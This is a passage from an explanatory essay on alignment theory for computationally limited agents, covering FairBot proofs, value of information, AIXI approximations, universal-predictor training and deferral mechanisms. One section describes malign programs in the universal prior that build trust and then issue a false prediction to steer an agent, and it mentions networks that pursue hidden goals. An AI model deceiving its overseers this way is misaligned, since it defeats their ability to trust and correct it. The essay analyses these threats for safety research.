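Critch says Christiano's belief that such a result should exist strongly influenced his decision to look for it. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) cites a version published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019.

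The result is good evidence that theorists can learn something true about limited agents by studying unlimited ones, because the unlimited theory correctly predicted what limited programs do when their limits are high enough. It doesn't show whether any real computer could reach those limits. Critch limits the length of the proofs but not the time spent looking for them. Even with an alphabet of ten symbols, there are 10<sup>1,000</sup> strings of 1,000 characters, far too many to try. He also doesn't calculate the threshold, and if *k* is too small for any proof to fit, both FairBots defect.

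### When thinking stops being free

In 1967 I. J. Good, who later studied how agents should account for the cost of deliberation, proved that free information never hurts in expectation. Let *x* be what an agent could learn before it acts, and let *U*(*a* | *x*) be the expected value of action *a* once it knows *x*. Good's theorem is:

> average over *x* of max<sub>*a*</sub> *U*(*a* | *x*) ≥ max<sub>*a*</sub> [average over *x* of *U*(*a* | *x*)]

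The left side is what the agent can expect if it looks before choosing, and the right side is what it can expect if it doesn't. Looking can't make the average worse because the agent could always look and then do what it would have done anyway. (The theorem assumes that nobody rewards the agent for staying ignorant, as the predictor does in the example with the digit of pi.)

Suppose a merchant can buy a crate that has a 60 per cent chance of earning $100 and a 40 per cent chance of losing $50. Buying it unopened earns $40 on average. If she can open it first for free, she buys it only if it will make money, and earns $60 on average. The information is therefore worth $20. If opening the crate costs $30, she earns only $30 on average by opening it first, so she should buy it unopened.

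An agent with unlimited computing power never has to pay the $30 for information it can get by thinking. In ordinary problems it has no reason to stop thinking, so theorists can safely assume it has worked out everything relevant. For a limited agent, thinking more is a mistake whenever it costs more than it is worth.

This matters for the cost of alignment because checking an AI's work is a way of buying information. Suppose one output in a thousand contains a mistake that a check would catch, and each check costs a cent. If a mistake does $1 of damage, a check saves a tenth of a cent on average, which is less than it costs. If a mistake does $1,000 of damage, the same check saves $1 on average. If computing were free, the developer would check every output in both cases. The developer has to choose which outputs to check only when checks cost money, and that choice largely determines *c*.

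### Hostile programs in the universal prior

Limits can also remove a danger. Christiano argued in 2016 that hostile programs could take control of an agent that relies on Solomonoff induction.

Solomonoff induction considers every program that reproduces the data, including programs that simulate whole universes. Intelligent beings might evolve in one of these universes and realise that agents elsewhere base important decisions on Solomonoff induction. If these beings controlled their program's output, they could reproduce the data that such an agent sees, and the agent would come to trust the program's predictions. The beings could then make a false prediction at a critical moment to get the agent to do what they wanted.

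This matters only if the hostile program is short enough to get a lot of weight. An honest program has to contain the laws of physics and specify where in the universe the data come from. The simulated beings can work out which data are worth imitating, so their program may not need to include that location. If the honest program is 1,000 bits long and the hostile one is 950, the hostile program starts with 2<sup>50</sup>, or about 10<sup>15</sup>, times as much weight.

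The limit on Solomonoff induction's errors doesn't prevent this. It allows about 1,000 bits more loss than an honest program 1,000 bits long would have. Giving a probability of one in a thousand to what actually happens adds only about 10 bits of loss, so the limit leaves room for about a hundred such deceptions, and one might be enough.

The argument depends on ignoring running time. The hostile program has to simulate a universe until intelligent life evolves there and works out what is happening in ours. Suppose, for illustration, that this takes 10<sup>50</sup> steps and the honest program takes 10<sup>20</sup>. If each program's weight were divided by its running time, the hostile program would lose a factor of 10<sup>30</sup> relative to the honest one, a penalty of about 100 bits, which is twice its original advantage. But an exact simulation of our own physics would also be very slow,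 so a prior that penalises running time, such as a speed prior, might give more weight to rough approximations than to either program.

John Maxwell had this case in mind when he objected to studying alignment with unlimited computing. He wanted to know whether the problem would appear in any algorithm at a large enough scale or was a quirk of one particular ideal. If a penalty for running time removes the problem, it looks more like a quirk. Developers would still have to worry about the related danger that training might produce a network that predicts well while pursuing a goal of its own. Such a network wouldn't have to simulate a universe, so a limit on computing is much less likely to prevent this danger.

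### An AIXI small enough to run

Experiments are another way to find out which results hold for limited agents. Joel Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW, the best-known working approximation of AIXI, and described it in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009; journal version 2011). Their agent averages over decision trees that predict the next bit from up to *D* previous bits, rather than over all programs. It plans by sampling some possible futures at random rather than examining all of them.

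The averaging is exact and takes little computation. The method gives half the weight to a prediction that ignores the past and half to the possibility that the previous bit matters, then repeats this division one bit further back. With *D* = 10, this averages over more than 10<sup>181</sup> different trees, but each new bit changes only 11 nodes. This is possible because the trees share most of their branches, whereas AIXItl has to run each of its 2<sup>*l*</sup> programs separately.

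The method also uses little memory. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) shows that the number of nodes grows in proportion to the number of steps, *D*, and the number of bits the agent receives at each step. After 1,000 steps with *D* = 30 and 8 bits per step, that is about 240,000 nodes, up to a constant factor, compared with about a billion in a full tree.

The agent learned several small games from experience, including tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze. But it reduced the computation needed by giving up most of AIXI's comparator class. For example, a tree that looks back only a few digits can't continue the sequence 123456789101112, though a very short program can. Increasing *D* helps only if the agent sees each recent history often enough to learn from it, and with *D* = 30 there are about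 a billion possible histories. Sampling can also miss a rare future that matters. MC-AIXI-CTW therefore shows that averaging over many models can take little computation if the models have enough in common, but it doesn't show that this is possible for all programs.

### Networks trained on random programs

More recent work trains neural networks to do the averaging. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, generated random programs in a language with only seven instructions. They ran each program for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and trained networks to predict its output, one symbol at a time. Short programs turn up more often by chance, so a network that predicted this data as well as possible would be doing a form of Solomonoff induction with a time limit. (A program with 1,000 steps and 200 memory cells has no room for a hostile civilisation.)

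They tested five kinds of network, each in three sizes. These included transformers, the design behind large language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates its memory. Each network trained on 64 million sequences of up to 256 symbols, or about 16 billion symbols in all.

One experiment used training data from random prediction trees instead of random programs. The averaging method from MC-AIXI-CTW calculates the best possible predictions for such data. The largest transformer matched these predictions, and the largest LSTM came very close. But on sequences four times as long as those in training, the transformers failed and the LSTMs did best.

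No one can calculate the ideal predictions for the random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues used the length of the program behind each sequence to calculate a rough upper limit on the loss of Solomonoff induction. All the networks had a lower loss than this limit, and the larger ones generally did best. This is encouraging because the networks never saw the programs, but the limit is too loose to show how close they came to the ideal. Training on random programs also made the transformers slightly more accurate on a set of 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a string.

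Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that language models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt could be a sign that they roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. They don't claim that their own networks are as general as Solomonoff induction. One obstacle is that a network has a fixed number of layers, but without shortcuts it would need about as many layers as the program it is simulating has steps.

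Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, generated training data with random neural networks instead of random programs. He fed random characters into small LSTMs with random weights, which produced text with some regular patterns. He then passed some of that text through further random LSTMs to make its patterns more complex. Bloem trained transformers on about 20 million of these sequences, each 512 characters long. The transformers ranged from 384 units wide with 16 blocks of layers to 1,024 units wide with 34. Training the largest took three five-day runs on a single graphics processor.

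Bloem tested the transformers on data unlike anything in their training. On every test, they did better than random guessing, which needs 8 bits per character. On Wikipedia articles, a German book and computer code, they clearly beat a simple statistical model that predicts each character from up to five previous ones, and larger transformers did better than smaller ones. The simple model beat them on most of the artificial tests. One test they failed to solve consists of six random bits followed by the same six in reverse order, a pattern that a truly universal predictor would learn easily.

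Bloem also trained the transformer of width 512 further, on either Wikipedia or the code of the Linux operating system. It reached about the same final performance as a transformer without the earlier training, but needed about a million fewer sequences. This comparison leaves out the 20 million random sequences used in the earlier training. If every sequence takes the same compute, the earlier training would save as much compute as it used only after about 20 such tasks. Bloem considers the omission fair when many tasks share the same pre-trained network, but for anyone with only one task, the earlier training uses more compute than it saves.

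### Small average errors in rare situations

Trained networks only approximate the ideal predictor, so it matters how quickly its guarantees weaken as the approximation gets worse. Two theoretical preprints from October 2026 address this, though neither involved training a network.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, define *η* as a network's average excess log loss over a whole sequence, in bits, relative to the ideal predictor. Averaged over all environments, with simpler ones given more weight, the extra prediction error is at most proportional to *η*. But in a single environment whose shortest program has *K* bits, it can be as large as *η*·2<sup>*K*</sup>, up to a constant. With *η* = 0.01, and ignoring the constant, that is about 10 for a 10-bit program and 11 billion for a 40-bit one.

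Their construction shows how a small average can hide a large error. Suppose the ideal predictor assigns a certain opening sequence a probability of one in a million. After that opening, the network gives 0 and 1 equal chances for each of the next 10,000 bits. This adds at most 1 bit of loss per prediction, which comes to at most 0.01 bits in total when averaged over all sequences. A developer who looked only at the average would hardly notice. But in an environment that always begins this way, the network fails 10,000 times in a row.

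More training data from neglected environments would help. If no environment is more than *C* times as common in use as it was in training, the error grows roughly in proportion to *C*·*η*, plus a term for log *C*. Li and Teng see this as a reason to generate extra examples of important but rare tasks. To use this for safety, developers would have to know in advance which rare situations matter. The theorem proves only that a network with a small average error can fail badly in a rare environment, not that networks trained in the usual way do.

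An agent can make the problem worse because its actions determine which predictions it relies on. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) gives an example, shown here with 20 yes-or-no choices. Every sequence of choices succeeds half the time, except 20 noes, which succeeds a quarter of the time. The agent's model is correct about the other sequences but predicts that 20 noes will succeed three quarters of the time. Random exploration tries this sequence about once in a million attempts, so the model's average excess loss is less than a millionth of a bit. A planner that trusts the model will nevertheless choose 20 noes every time, because the model wrongly rates that sequence as the most likely to succeed.

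The effects of the two kinds of rarity can multiply. If the agent takes some action 100 times as often in use as in training, the penalty in a rare environment can be another 100 times larger. Suwandi shows that the full penalty can apply to computable predictors as well as incomputable ones. But his examples may be very slow programs, and he leaves open whether limits on running time, memory or the training method would reduce the penalty. So nobody yet knows whether the result holds for the limited programs that people can use.

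Suwandi also examines Golden Handcuffs, a safety mechanism that Aram Ebtekar and Michael Cohen proposed in 2026. In it, an ideal agent hands control to a mentor when the value it expects falls below a threshold. A real agent can only estimate that value. If its estimate is never more than 0.5 too high, raising the threshold by 0.5 ensures that it defers to the mentor whenever the ideal agent would. It will also sometimes defer when the ideal agent would not.

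Even an agent that defers at exactly the right times may be unsafe when it acts without deferring. Suppose two actions look equally good to the ideal agent because each succeeds in one of two equally likely environments. The ideal agent breaks the tie in favour of the first action, but a tiny error leads the real agent to choose the second. Neither agent defers, and in the environment where the first action succeeds, the ideal agent always succeeds and the real agent always fails.

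### Better predictors and the cost of alignment

The experiments by Grau-Moya and colleagues are good evidence that a network can learn to average over many hypotheses, at least where someone can calculate the right answer and compare the network's output with it. They also make Jessica Taylor's plan to replace an ideal predictor with a trained one look more practical than it did in 2015. The theorems about rare situations show where the trained predictor could be dangerous, even if it predicts very well on average.

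None of this work measures the overhead *c*. Aligned and unaligned developers could use the same predictor with the same resources, just as they could use the same logical inductor. To measure *c*, researchers would have to compare an aligned system with an unaligned rival of similar ability, and these experiments include neither.

Cheaper prediction might increase the overhead. In the earlier example, adding 50,000 dollars of other computing to a million-dollar predictor gave a *c* of 1.05. If the predictor's price fell to 100,000 dollars and the other computing still cost 50,000, *c* would be 1.5. The safe system's developer would be at a greater relative disadvantage, even though the system would cost much less.

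The extra deferrals in Suwandi's analysis come closer to a cost of alignment, because the agent needs them to keep a safety property when its predictor is imperfect. If an agent hands over one decision in a hundred, and each of those costs 500 times as much as a decision the agent makes itself, the average decision costs about 6 times as much as one the agent makes itself. If a higher threshold doubles the number of deferrals, that figure rises to about 11. Suwandi's theorems limit how far the threshold has to move, but the number of extra deferrals depends on how often the agent's estimates fall between the old and new thresholds.
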